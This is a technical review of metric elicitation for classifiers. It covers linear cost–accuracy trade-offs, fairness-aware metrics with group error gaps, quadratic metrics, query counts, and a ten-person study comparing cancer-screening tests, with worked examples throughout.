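To compare cancers found with savings, the search needs to know the largest saving available at each level of accuracy. In the two-class problem, the data determine the corresponding edge, but they do not determine what a more accurate model costs. Bhateja and colleagues assume that the edge is a quarter of an ellipse. If the largest saving is A, the best classifier for weights m on cancer and 1 − m on savings has a correct share of ζ₁·sin θ and a saving of A·cos θ, where

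tan θ = ζ₁·m/(A·(1 − m)).

In the simulation, such a classifier labels every patient as class 1, except a random fraction who get an impossible label. The doctor would therefore have to choose between two useless models, one of which fails more often but costs less.

The units matter too. Suppose a third of the patients have cancer and the clinic can save up to €20,000 a year, which it enters as A = 20. Four of the first five classifiers then find at most 5% of the cancers. If the doctor values one more cancer found among 900 patients at €1,000, her m is 0.9989, and an error of 0.0005 in m could put the estimated value anywhere from about €690 to €1,820. If savings were measured in units of €60,000, the same error in m would change the estimate by less than 1%.

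Bhateja and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten million artificial cases with a simulated oracle. At a tolerance of 0.001, it recovered the weights to two decimal places in all four reported set-ups. The two set-ups with two classes and two attributes took 120 comparisons each, and the two with three of each took 200 each. These results confirm that the binary search works when the edge is known and the oracle makes no mistakes. They do not show whether a clinic could find the edge for real models or whether a doctor could answer the questions.

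The paper also states the assumed trade-off incorrectly for costs. It says the best achievable cost term must increase as the required accuracy rises. Since costs are negative numbers, an increase would mean a lower cost for more accurate models, but a stricter accuracy requirement can never improve the best available cost. The term has to decrease, as it does in the experiments.

Bhateja and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real data and that their method needs a known trade-off. If the trade-off is unknown, they suggest searching for the best classifier by bisection. The method also requires every attribute to have a constant value per unit. This excludes attributes such as the length of a chatbot's answers, because more detail helps at first and then becomes tiresome. Each classifier also has a single cost for the whole population, so the metric cannot represent a model that is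 cheap to run in one country and expensive in another.

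## Metrics that include fairness between groups

A confusion matrix for a whole population can hide large differences between groups. Suppose two screening tests each miss 20 of 100 cancers, 50 of which are in women and 50 in men. The first test misses ten in each group, while the second misses 20 in men and none in women. If the tests raise equally many false alarms, every metric in the previous sections gives them the same score, although many people would call the second one unfair. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) extends the method to oracles who care about such differences.

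### Conflicting measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness between groups. Statistical parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to flag the same share of the actual positives in each group, and equalised odds also requires equal false-positive rates.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose 10% of women and 20% of men have cancer, and a test finds 80% of the cancers and flags 10% of the healthy people in both groups. The test satisfies equalised odds but flags 17% of women and 24% of men, which violates statistical parity. To flag equal shares, the clinic would have to give the two groups different error rates.

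Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and people want different things. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) gives the example of bail. A defendant does not want to stay in jail needlessly, a judge does not want to release someone who will commit another crime, and society may worry about bias against disadvantaged groups.

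### A cost for errors and a cost for gaps

Groups differ in size and prevalence, so Hiranandani and colleagues describe each group by its predictive rates, which divide by the size of the true class. With two classes, group g has a miss rate r₁, the share of its cancers that the classifier misses, and a false-alarm rate r₂, the share of its healthy people that the classifier flags. The overall rates are averages of the group rates, weighted by τ, each group's share of the cancers or of the healthy people. The discrepancies d₁ and d₂ are the absolute differences between the two groups' rates. The metric is

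Ψ = (1 − λ)·(a₁·r₁ + a₂·r₂) + λ·(b₁·d₁ + b₂·d₂).

The weights are nonnegative, the vectors a and b each have length one, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Ψ is a cost, so lower is better. The paper's formal definition of a query has the oracle prefer the higher Ψ, but reversing the oracle's answers corrects this.

With b = (1, 0), the second term measures only violations of equal opportunity. With both weights positive, it measures violations of equalised odds. An oracle with λ = 0 ignores the groups, and one with λ = 1 judges classifiers only by the gaps. Statistical parity does not fit the formula, because the share of a group that a classifier flags also depends on the group's prevalence. Because the formula uses absolute values, a gap that harms women counts the same as an equal gap that harms men, so the metric cannot represent the preferences of someone who worries more about a group that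 is already worse off. A gap of 20 points is also penalised exactly twice as much as a gap of 10. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) removes this last restriction.

As an example, take a clinic that screens 500 women and 500 men, with 50 cancers in each group. The doctor would accept 12 false alarms for one more cancer found. One point of the overall miss rate is one cancer, and one point of the false-alarm rate is nine healthy people, so a₁/a₂ is 12/9 and a = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that b = (0.96, 0.28) and λ = 0.2. Then

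Ψ = 0.64·r₁ + 0.48·r₂ + 0.192·d₁ + 0.056·d₂.

To this doctor, a ten-point gap in miss rates is as bad as three more missed cancers in 100.

In a published review for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a referee of *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) points out that in medicine it may be unacceptable to give one group a worse classifier than necessary just to equalise the rates. The metric allows this. If the test misses fewer cancers in women than in men, missing another woman's cancer raises the overall miss rate but narrows the gap. The doctor in the example would still count that as a loss, but if her λ were above about 0.29, she would prefer the test that misses more women's cancers, even though no man would benefit.

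### Keeping the questions where the metric is linear

The linear method needs one fixed weight for each error rate, but the absolute values make the weight depend on which group has the higher rate. When women have the higher miss rate, the doctor's weight on it is 0.32 + 0.192 = 0.512, because another missed cancer among them also widens the gap. When women have the lower miss rate, the weight falls to 0.32 − 0.192 = 0.128. A search that mixed questions from these two cases could end at a ratio of weights that is wrong for both.

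However, Ψ is linear as long as the sign of each difference stays the same, so Hiranandani and colleagues choose questions for which they know the signs in advance. They use the sphere search from the previous section, with a sphere of rates that every group can achieve. This requires the classes to be distinguishable within every group, not just overall.

With two classes, the sphere is a circle centred on random guessing, where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 50%. In the example, its radius is 0.2, the value used in the paper's experiments. As before, the doctor's favourite point on the circle gives the direction of her weights.

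The first step gives women and men the same rates. Both discrepancies are then zero, so the search recovers the error weights a. The second step holds the men at a constant rule and varies only the women's test. If the clinic flags every man, it misses no man's cancer and raises a false alarm for every healthy man. Women then always have the higher miss rate and the lower false-alarm rate. If it flags no man, both signs reverse. The three searches go as follows:

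| What happens to the men | Her favourite test for women: miss rate | False-alarm rate | Direction of her weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as the women | 34.0% | 38.0% | 0.80, 0.60 |
| Clinic flags every man | 31.2% | 43.2% | 0.94, 0.34 |
| Clinic flags no man | 42.1% | 31.6% | 0.40, 0.92 |

When the clinic flags every man, the doctor accepts more false alarms among women, because they narrow the gap. The size of this shift reveals her fairness weights. Write β for λ·b/(1 − λ). Women account for half of each class, so their share of the error weights is (0.4, 0.3), and the two searches with constant rules give

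(0.3 − β₂)/(0.4 + β₁) = 0.36 and (0.3 + β₂)/(0.4 − β₁) = 2.31.

The solution is β = (0.24, 0.07). Rescaling it to length one gives b = (0.96, 0.28), as it should.

The weights in this step can be negative, so each search starts by finding their signs, using one comparison per kind of error. If the weight on women's misses were negative when the clinic flags no man, the doctor would be willing to miss more women's cancers just to narrow the gap. The clinic would then know, before it trained anything, that the doctor had the preference that worried the referee.

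The third step is to find λ. The clinic replaces the men's test with a coin toss and considers only women's tests with both error rates at least 50%, so that women always do worse. For each candidate value of λ, the clinic uses the known a and b to calculate the best of these tests. The five-point search then finds the candidate whose test the doctor likes best. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that her score has a single peak, at the true λ.

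The doctor has to compare tests that differ very little. On the largest circle that fits, the test for λ = 0 misses 51.7% of women's cancers and flags 53.3% of healthy women, while the test for λ = 0.25 misses 51.0% and flags 54.3%. The doctor's penalties for the two tests differ by 0.0003. One more missed cancer in 100 adds 0.0064 to the penalty, so she would have to notice a difference about a twentieth as large.

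The clinic can skip this search, because the second step already determines λ. Since b has length one, the length of β is λ/(1 − λ). Here that length is 0.25, so λ = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Hiranandani and colleagues discard the length when they rescale β, and then search for λ separately. Their search fails when b points in the same direction as the first group's share of the error weights, because every candidate λ then leads to the same test. In this clinic, that would happen with any doctor who weighs gaps in the same proportion as errors, but her λ could still be calculated from the length of β.

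All three steps ask the doctor to judge classifiers that nobody would use, such as one that flags every man, which raises the same doubt about her answers as the search on the lower edge. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest showing experts visualisations of the rates, but they did not test these questions on people. The user study in Hiranandani's thesis covers only a linear metric with two classes and no groups.

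### More than two groups

With m groups there are M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has its own list of fairness weights. The first step stays the same. In the second, the clinic applies a constant rule to some of the groups and one common test to all the others. Groups treated the same way have no gap between them, so the answers depend only on the pairs whose two groups are treated differently.

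With three groups, holding groups 1 and 2 constant gives the sum of the weights for the pairs 1–3 and 2–3. Holding 1 and 3 constant gives the sum for 1–2 and 2–3, and holding 2 and 3 constant gives the sum for 1–2 and 1–3. Adding the last two sums, subtracting the first and halving the result gives the weights for the pair 1–2. In general, the clinic needs M different divisions, each with two searches.

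Hiranandani and colleagues write that holding two groups constant at a time works in most cases. It fails with four groups, because holding groups 1 and 2 constant separates the same pairs of groups as holding groups 3 and 4 constant. The six possible choices therefore give only three different equations for six unknowns. The clinic can get the missing equations by holding single groups constant. If the oracle gives every pair of groups the same weights, one division is enough for any number of groups.

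### Query counts and wrong answers

The method runs 1 + 2M sphere searches and one search for λ. With q = k² − k kinds of error and a tolerance of ε, each sphere search takes 16·(q − 1)·log₂(π/(2ε)) comparisons and the search for λ takes 4·log₂(1/ε). For a tolerance of 0.001, with both logarithms rounded up, the totals are:

| Classes | Groups | Numbers to recover | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
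| 2 | 2 | 5 | 568 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1,272 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 2,680 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 5 | 221 | 70,264 |

The number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and Hiranandani and colleagues conjecture that no method can improve on this growth. At ten seconds per answer, the smallest case, with 568 comparisons, takes over an hour and a half, and the largest takes about 195 hours. With two classes there is only one angle to find, so the four repetitions of each search that the formula assumes are unnecessary. Testing ratios directly with one comparison per halving, and calculating λ from β, would reduce the 568 comparisons to 33 plus a few for the signs.

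The guarantees use the same noise model as before, except that ε_Ω is now a difference in cost. If ρ is the radius of the sphere, the error in a is at most of order √q·(ε + √(ε_Ω/ρ)), and the error in the fairness weights is at most of order m·q·(ε + √(ε_Ω/ρ)). The bound for λ contains the square root of the bound for the fairness weights, because the search for λ uses estimates of a and b that already contain small errors. To halve that part of the bound, ε has to fall to a quarter of its value and ε_Ω to a sixteenth. The error bound for β doesn't have this additional square root, which is another reason to calculate λ from the length of β.

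Suppose the doctor in the example may confuse options whose costs differ by less than 0.001, about a sixth of a missed cancer in 100. She could then answer any of the four comparisons in the first round of the search for λ wrongly.

The guarantees also exclude oracles with λ equal to 0 or 1. If λ is 1, every comparison in the first step is a tie, so a cannot be recovered from the answers. If λ is 0, the gaps never affect the answers, so b cannot be recovered.

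### Tests with simulated oracles

Hiranandani and colleagues generated 100 random metrics for every combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, and tried to recover them at a tolerance of 0.001. They report that the recovered metrics are close to the true ones. The error in *a* grows only with the number of classes, the error in λ grows only with the number of groups, and the error in the fairness weights grows with both.

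The tests used a sphere with an assumed radius of 0.2, not one computed from data. For rates, the limit on the radius from the previous section becomes 1/(k·√(k − 1)), which is 0.24 for k = 3 classes, 0.14 for four and 0.10 for five. Half of the tests therefore included rates that not even a perfect learning algorithm could achieve. A simulated oracle can still evaluate a formula at those points, so the tests confirm the algebra, but questions to a real oracle would have to come from a smaller sphere, where options are harder to tell apart.

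A second experiment asked whether the recovered metric ranks real classifiers correctly. It used four datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Classes | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30,000 | 2 | 2, by gender |
| Adult | 43,156 | 2 | 3, by race |
| Wine | 6,497 | 3 | 2, by colour |
| Crime | 1,907 | 3 | 3, by race |

For each dataset, Hiranandani and colleagues trained 100 classifiers and ranked them by 100 random oracle metrics, by the recovered versions of those metrics and by several defaults. One default gave all errors and gaps equal weight and set λ to 0.5. Others used the order of the oracle's weights but not their size, or combined some fixed parts with elicited values for the rest. The recovered metrics reproduced the oracle's ranking almost perfectly, and more closely than any default did.

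It is less clear how much the advantage over default metrics matters in practice. The experiment used two scores, one that emphasises the top of the ranking of classifiers and one that counts all pairs equally. A NeurIPS referee noted that by the first score most defaults did well on the Crime dataset, and many did almost as well as the recovered metric on the other datasets. The first score is the relevant one for a clinic that only wants the best classifier. The referee also asked how often defaults would fail for metrics that people plausibly hold, since random weights may be unusual.

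### Fixed groups and separate classifiers

The method requires non-overlapping groups that the clinic knows in advance. Someone concerned about both sex and race could define a group for every combination, but two sexes and three races make six groups and 15 pairs. Another referee objected that the method gives an expert no way to decide which groups matter, which is one of the main things she could contribute. Hiranandani and colleagues list overlapping groups, changing groups and errors in the group data among the limitations of their approach.

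Equal rates can also hide discrimination inside a group. The same referee imagines a hiring system that accepts qualified applicants from one group only if they live near the workplace, and from the other only if they live far away. Both groups can still have the same rates, so no metric of this form can detect the difference, but an expert who examined the classifier itself would see it. The summary of the reviews that NeurIPS published also asked for a clearer account of the distinctions that may be hidden when classifiers are reduced to rates.

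Most of the questions assume a separate classifier for each group. A clinic cannot build these classifiers if it does not record group membership, and a lender that applies different thresholds to men and women may break discrimination law, depending on the country. The clinic could still ask the doctor to compare hypothetical rates, but it could not run the comparison as an A/B test. Once it knows Ψ, however, the clinic can use Ψ to score any classifier whose error rates it can measure for each group, including one that ignores group membership.

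### Rating the importance of fairness

Zhang and colleagues ask a policy maker to compare the criteria directly. Their example is a loan classifier trained on part of the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 past applicants in which people under 26 were less likely to have a good rating. The criteria are profit, statistical parity, and a weighted version of equalised odds. For each pair, the policy maker says which criterion is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. She compares fixed amounts, such as $100 of profit per applicant with a 0.1 reduction in the parity gap.

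The ratings form a three-by-three matrix, and its main eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1, gives the weights. For instance, someone who finds profit and parity equally important, and each twice as important as equalised odds, gets weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The system then searches for the best pair of approval thresholds, one for applicants under 26 and one for the rest:

| Priority | Weights: profit, parity, odds | Profit per applicant | Parity gap | Odds gap |
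|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | $130 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Parity | 0.09, 0.82, 0.09 | $40 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Equalised odds | 0.09, 0.09, 0.82 | −$250 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | $110 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

The balanced policy earns $20 less per applicant than the most profitable one. It almost closes the parity gap but widens the odds gap, so the two ideas of fairness conflict here as well.

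This approach needs three questions, while the pairwise method needs hundreds, and it can detect contradictory ratings so that new ones can be collected. However, it recovers much less, because it determines only the relative weights of the three criteria. Zhang and colleagues assume that the policy maker already knows the cost of each error (here, a bad loan loses $10,000 and a good one earns $2,000) and that the two fairness measures are the right ones. Because the rating scale stops at 9, no criterion can receive a weight above 0.82.

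The questions are also harder to answer. To say that parity is three times as important as profit, a policy maker has to understand both measures and quantify their relative importance. Hiranandani and colleagues criticise such ratio questions for this reason. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect users to struggle with them, and propose comparisons between complete options as future work. They think these comparisons would take more questions but give more reliable weights. Neither paper tested this on people.

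### Whose preference counts

Both methods produce one set of weights, but the people affected by a classifier may disagree about what fairness means. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose fairness measures for different features of the people a system judges. They tended to decide first whether they cared about groups or individuals, and one said that "individual fairness is what matters". Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment, which group error rates cannot measure. According to the same study, AI experts often choose group measures such as statistical parity. Ψ cannot represent either preference, so the search would return weights that misrepresent what both kinds of oracle want.

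People also disagree about whether fairness should count at all. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped participants in an online study by the metrics they preferred for a job-matching system. The 89% of participants in two of the clusters cared only about performance, while those in the three small clusters generally cared about fairness. According to the study, averaging could marginalize such minorities. If 89 people have a λ of 0 and 11 have a λ of 0.5, for example, the average is 0.055. With a majority vote on each comparison, the 11 could have no influence, since they would lose whenever the other 89 agreed.

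Hiranandani suggests using groups of ethicists or other relevant decision makers as the oracle, but this leaves open who should belong to the group. Zhang and colleagues say their rating method has an extension that combines the preferences of several people, such as judges who want less crime and citizens who want less racial bias. Someone must still decide how much each person's ratings count. A clinic could instead run the elicitation separately for doctors and for patients from each group, to learn how far apart their values of λ are before anyone chooses a compromise.

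## Quadratic metrics

A linear metric gives the tenth percentage point of missed cancers the same weight as the first. A doctor may disagree, because she can tolerate a test that misses one cancer in a hundred but loses trust in one that misses ten. Suppose her cost is

r₁ + r₂ + 2r₁² + r₂²,

where r₁ is the miss rate, r₂ is the false-alarm rate and lower is better. The first point of missed cancers then costs her 0.0102 and the tenth costs 0.0138, about a third more.

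Metrics with squared terms can also give better scores to classifiers with balanced error rates. Q-mean, a metric for data in which some classes are rare, averages the squared error rates of the classes, so with two classes it is ½(r₁² + r₂²), and lower is better. If one cancer test misses no cancers and flags 40% of healthy people, a second misses 40% of cancers and flags no healthy people, and a third has a rate of 20% for both errors, their Q-means are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, so the third test ranks first. No linear metric can produce this ranking, because the third test's error rates are the averages of the other two tests' rates, which makes its linear score the average of their scores. Linear-fractional metrics such as F1 can't produce it either, because their scores only rise, only fall or stay constant along the straight line between the first two tests.

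*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, which Hiranandani and colleagues released in 2020 and published at the conference UAI in 2022, extends the method to metrics of the form

φ(r) = a·r + ½·rᵀBr.

Here r lists the q error rates, a holds one linear weight for each, and B is a symmetric q-by-q table of quadratic weights. B₁₁ is how fast the penalty for another miss grows with the miss rate, and B₁₂ is how fast it grows with the false-alarm rate. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so they are scaled to make the squares of all entries in a and B add up to 1. Before this scaling, the doctor above has a = (1, 1), B₁₁ = 4, B₂₂ = 2 and B₁₂ = 0. Quadratic metrics also cover a clinic that wants to flag a fixed share of patients and penalises the squared difference from that target.

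### Solving for two rates by hand

Near any point, a smooth metric is almost linear. If the clinic asks only about tests whose rates lie in a small sphere around that point, the linear search recovers the direction of the metric's gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each error rate matters relative to the others. The gradient of a quadratic metric changes at a constant rate, B, so the clinic measures the direction at several points and solves for the weights.

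With two rates, the spheres are circles. Suppose every pair of rates within 0.2 of random guessing is achievable, and the clinic uses circles of radius 0.05. To stay inside the achievable area, their centres can be at most 0.15 from random guessing. If the circles are small enough to ignore the curvature within them, the doctor's answers give these ratios:

| Miss rate at centre | False-alarm rate at centre | Cost of another miss point, in false-alarm points |
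|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.80 |
| 35% | 50% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.304 |

The overall scale is free, so the clinic can set the cost of another false-alarm point at random guessing to 1. The cost of another miss point there is then 1.5. Moving 0.15 along one axis adds 0.15 times the corresponding column of B, which gives

(1.5 + 0.15·B₁₁)/(1 + 0.15·B₁₂) = 1.8,

(1.5 − 0.15·B₁₁)/(1 − 0.15·B₁₂) = 1.2,

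(1.5 + 0.15·B₁₂)/(1 + 0.15·B₂₂) = 1.304.

Multiplying out the first two equations and adding them gives 3 = 3 + 0.09·B₁₂, so B₁₂ is 0. Then B₁₁ is 2 and B₂₂ is 1. The gradient at random guessing is the vector a plus B times the rates there, so a₁ = 1.5 − 2·0.5 = 0.5 and a₂ = 1 − 1·0.5 = 0.5. Doubling these coefficients gives the doctor's metric.

The clinic needs the centre at 35% because each search returns a ratio, not a length. A quadratic metric of two rates has five weights, or four once the scale is fixed, and each circle gives one equation. For q rates, the algorithm runs q + 2 searches, centred on random guessing, one point along each axis, and one point in the opposite direction. Implementations should solve the separate equations, because the combined formula in Hiranandani's thesis omits the distance between the centres and a factor in one of its terms.

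### Oracles the method cannot handle

The equations have no unique solution if the ratio is the same at 65% and 35% misses. If the doctor's metric curves only in the false-alarm rate, the clinic can place the opposite pair of centres on that axis instead. But if her metric is linear, the ratio is the same everywhere, and no choice of centres helps. A weighted sum of error rates is never negative, so the sum, which is linear, and its square, which is quadratic, rank every pair of tests the same way, and comparisons cannot distinguish them.

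Both satisfy the assumptions behind Hiranandani's error guarantee, which require the gradient to be nonzero at every centre, so the guarantee can't hold for both. A clinic that finds the same ratio at every centre should report a linear metric.

Hiranandani defends the assumption that the gradient is nonzero at random guessing as reasonable, because for a convex metric it means only that random guessing isn't optimal. But one of his own examples can violate it. If a clinic cares only about flagging half of its patients, a coin toss meets that target, so the gradient at random guessing is zero.

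### How many comparisons the weights require

The number of comparisons grows as q²·log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance of each search. This is proportional to the number of weights, apart from the logarithm. Hiranandani also proves a lower bound of order q²·log(1/(q√q·ε)) for reaching an error of q√q·ε, so no method can avoid the growth with q². Using the same linear search as for multiclass metrics, with a tolerance of 0.01 and two cycles through the angles where there is more than one, the totals are:

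| Classes | Error rates | Free weights | Searches | Comparisons | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 128 | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 26 | 8 | 2,560 | 7 hours |
| 4 | 12 | 89 | 14 | 9,856 | 27 hours |
| 5 | 20 | 229 | 22 | 26,752 | 74 hours |

If the clinic knows that the errors don't interact, B is diagonal and the count grows with q instead of q². With three or more classes, the searches produce more ratios than the algorithm uses. For three classes, they produce 40 and the equations need 26. The clinic could use the other 14 to check whether a quadratic metric fits the doctor's answers.

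Research on recommendations offers another way to ask fewer questions. In the ideal-point model, a user prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point, using a distance that weights the items' features and their combinations by unknown amounts. Squaring and expanding this distance gives a quadratic metric. The doctor's ideal point would be a miss rate of −25% and a false-alarm rate of −50%, which means that she always wants fewer errors. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) treats both the ideal point and the distance as unknown. For d features, *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) counts d(d + 1)/2 + d unknowns, as many as a quadratic metric has before its scale is fixed.

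Each person needs to answer fewer comparisons when several people use the same distance, even if their ideal points differ. *One for All* (2022) finds that each of K users needs to answer about d + d²/K noisy comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 12 error rates, this expression is 156 for a single doctor and 24 for each of 12 doctors. However, the doctors would have to agree on B, and a clinic might also want to find out whether they do.

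### Small spheres and unreliable answers

A small sphere makes the linear approximation better, but it also makes the options harder to tell apart. Both effects appear in a search around random guessing for the doctor above, whose true ratio there is 1.50. Suppose that, with her weights scaled as in the definition, she may confuse tests whose costs differ by less than 0.001:

| Radius of circle | Ratio at her favourite point | Ratios at points she may confuse with it |
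|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.06 to 1.73 |
| 0.05 | 1.46 | 0.91 to 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 0.5 to 13 |

At a radius of 0.05, the curvature hardly matters, but her possible mistakes span a wider range than the four ratios in the hand calculation, so the clinic could not recover B from her answers. Yet few people could be expected to judge more finely than a cost of 0.001, which is only about a sixth of a percentage point of missed cancers. A larger radius reduces the effect of the mistakes but moves the centres closer together, so the ratios differ less. At a radius of 0.2, the only centre that fits is random guessing.

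Hiranandani's guarantee contains the same conflict. If the small spheres have radius ϱ and the oracle can err when two costs differ by less than ε_Ω, the error in a is at most of order

q·(ε + √(ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ)),

and the error in B is at most √q times as large. The ϱ under the root comes from curvature. Within the sphere, the metric differs from its linear approximation by at most ϱ²/2, which has the same effect as oracle mistakes of that size. The linear search turns a mistake of size δ into an error of about √(δ/ϱ), so ϱ² becomes √ϱ. In the table, the curvature does less damage than this, since the error it causes shrinks roughly in proportion to the radius.

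The expression under the root is smallest when ϱ = √ε_Ω. For an ε_Ω of 0.001, the best radius is about 0.03 and the root is about 0.25, before multiplying by q and the unstated constants. Halving the root would require the doctor's threshold for mistakes, ε_Ω, to fall to a sixteenth of its value. Asking more questions reduces only ε.

### What a linear fit would miss

A clinic could instead ask about the whole circle of radius 0.2 and treat the doctor's metric as linear, with a ratio of 1.34, but it would then rank some useful tests wrongly. Suppose one test misses 10% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy people, and another has rates of 15% and 14%. The linear metric gives them penalties of 0.334 and 0.341, so it favours the first. The doctor's own penalties are 0.360 and 0.355, so she prefers the second. The linear ratio overestimates her concern about misses for these tests because it comes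 from questions about tests that miss around half of all cancers, where she minds misses most.

For this doctor, the mistake is equivalent to only about a third of a percentage point of missed cancers, but it is far more serious for an oracle who uses Q-mean. The linear search would give her equal weights, under which the three tests at the start of this section tie, although under Q-mean the balanced one has half the cost of the others. The case for the quadratic method therefore depends on how nonlinear the oracle's costs are. The recent extensions by Bhateja and colleagues and Lopes de Souza and colleagues still use linear metrics.

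### Squared gaps between groups

Fairness was the main reason for the quadratic extension. If the metric squares the gaps between groups instead of taking their absolute values, a gap twice as large is penalised four times as much, which can reverse a preference between two tests. Suppose one test has a 12-point gap in miss rates and no gap in false alarms, and another has 7-point gaps in both. With equal weights, the first test has the smaller sum of absolute gaps (12 against 14), but the second has the smaller sum of squares (98 against 144).

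For two groups, such as women and men, the new metric is

(1 − λ)·a·r + (λ/2)·(r_w − r_m)ᵀB(r_w − r_m),

where r_w and r_m hold the error rates of the women and the men, B has a fixed total size, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the earlier metric. With more groups, the metric adds one such term for every pair. If B₁₂ is positive, it is worse for one group to have both more misses and more false alarms than for each group to have more of one. The absolute-gap metric cannot make that distinction. Like the earlier metric, however, the new one cannot give extra weight to harm to women, and it does not fit statistical parity when the groups differ in prevalence.

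To recover the weights, the clinic decides every man's result by coin toss and varies only the women's test. The linear part of the doctor's cost then comes from a and the quadratic part from the fairness weights, so the two-rate procedure finds both. A squared gap is smooth where the two groups' rates meet, so the clinic no longer has to keep one group's rates above the other's, as it did with absolute values. The relative sizes of the two parts determine λ, so the clinic doesn't have to search for it separately. With more than two groups, the clinic repeats the procedure for different divisions of the groups, as before.

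The same value of λ expresses a different trade-off in each form. In the earlier example, with a λ of 0.2, a ten-point gap in miss rates was as bad as three more missed cancers in 100. If the clinic keeps λ, a and the relative fairness weights but squares the gaps, the same gap is only as bad as 0.3 more missed cancers in 100, and a 20-point gap is as bad as 1.2. A committee that agreed on "20% fairness" would therefore also have to specify the formula.

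### Simulations

Hiranandani tested the quadratic procedure on 100 random metrics for each number of classes from two to five, with simulated oracles and a tolerance of 0.01. The recovered weights were generally close to the true ones. A baseline that gave every weight the same value had errors about ten times as large. Results varied more with five classes, because in a few trials the gradient at one of the centres was nearly zero, which made the ratios unstable. In a separate test, errors were much larger for metrics drawn without restriction than for metrics whose gradients had at least one component above 0.01.

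For the fairness version, he varied the numbers of classes and groups from two to five. The errors in a and in the fairness weights grew as they did for absolute gaps, and the recovered λ was close to the true value.

These tests, like those of the linear fairness metric, assumed a feasible sphere of radius 0.2, which is too large for four or five classes. Unlike a doctor, a program can also distinguish costs that differ by a billionth, so it can use tiny spheres without making mistakes.

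### Higher powers

The same idea extends to polynomials of any degree. A cubic metric is almost quadratic near any point, so the clinic can run the quadratic procedure at several centres and calculate the cubic weights from the changes in B. For degree four it would repeat the cubic procedure, and so on for higher degrees. Hiranandani considers polynomials because they can approximate any continuous metric as closely as desired.

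But the number of weights grows quickly. Up to scale, a cubic metric has 8 free weights for two error rates, 82 for six and 1,769 for twenty. Each additional degree also requires smaller spheres within the existing ones, where the doctor would have to compare options that differ even less.

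## Whether people can answer the questions

The guarantees in the earlier sections apply to an oracle who understands the figures shown, scores them by one fixed metric of the assumed form, and answers wrongly only when two scores are close. A simulated oracle meets these assumptions by design, but a doctor may not. The research on metric elicitation appears to include only one experiment with people, which had ten subjects. Studies of charts, medical screening and moral judgement provide evidence on the individual assumptions.

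### Ten people compare cancer tests

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues ran the experiment for *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, and Hiranandani describes it more fully in his thesis. The subjects were 25 to 28 years old, and all had a graduate degree or were studying for one. Half knew nothing about machine learning. Only two reported any knowledge of healthcare, so the results provide little evidence about doctors.

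The researchers used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which has 699 cases, about 35% of them malignant. They estimated η(x) as in the earlier tests on real data and computed confusion matrices for 10,001 thresholds. Each subject worked through a website while sharing her screen on a video call. On the first pages, she had to read figures off the charts. One page then showed her two systems, one of which missed more cancers and raised more false alarms than the other, to check that she understood the task.

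The five-point search followed, with a tolerance of 0.05 on the threshold. Hiranandani notes that three comparisons per round are enough, so five rounds take at most 15 answers. The website then asked 15 more questions about randomly chosen matrices, without telling the subject that these had a different purpose. The researchers counted how often the recovered metric predicted her choice. The last two columns of this table are not from the study and show how often two simple rules would agree with each recovered metric:

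| Subjects | Weights on TP and TN | Ratio | Test answers predicted | "Fewest missed cancers" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7 | 0.969, 0.031 | 31 | 87%, 100% | 99% | 76% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 0.875, 0.125 | 7 | 87%, 93%, 93% | 95% | 80% |
| 2, 4, 10 | 0.859, 0.141 | 6.1 | 100%, 100%, 87% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.672, 0.328 | 2.0 | 73% | 86% | 89% |
| 8 | 0.641, 0.359 | 1.8 | 87% | 84% | 91% |

All ten subjects weighed a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm. The recovered metric predicted more than 85% of the test answers for nine subjects, and 136 of 150 across the whole group.

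Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge these scores without a baseline. A rough one follows from how the website chose the test pairs. The website drew both matrices in a pair from a disc of radius 0.1 around random guessing, so the line from one to the other was equally likely to point in any direction. Two linear metrics therefore disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by π. By this formula, accuracy would agree with the recovered metrics on 81% of pairs on average, and a rule that always picks the system with fewer missed cancers would agree on 94%.

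These percentages mean that 15 random pairs can hardly distinguish a carefully recovered ratio from no ratio. In about half of such pairs, one system finds more cancers and also raises fewer false alarms, so every sensible metric ranks that system higher. A stricter test would use only pairs with a real trade-off, close to the subject's recovered ratio. The percentages don't prove that the simple rule would have predicted the subjects' answers better, because they compare one metric with another, while the study's scores compare a metric with a person who can make mistakes.

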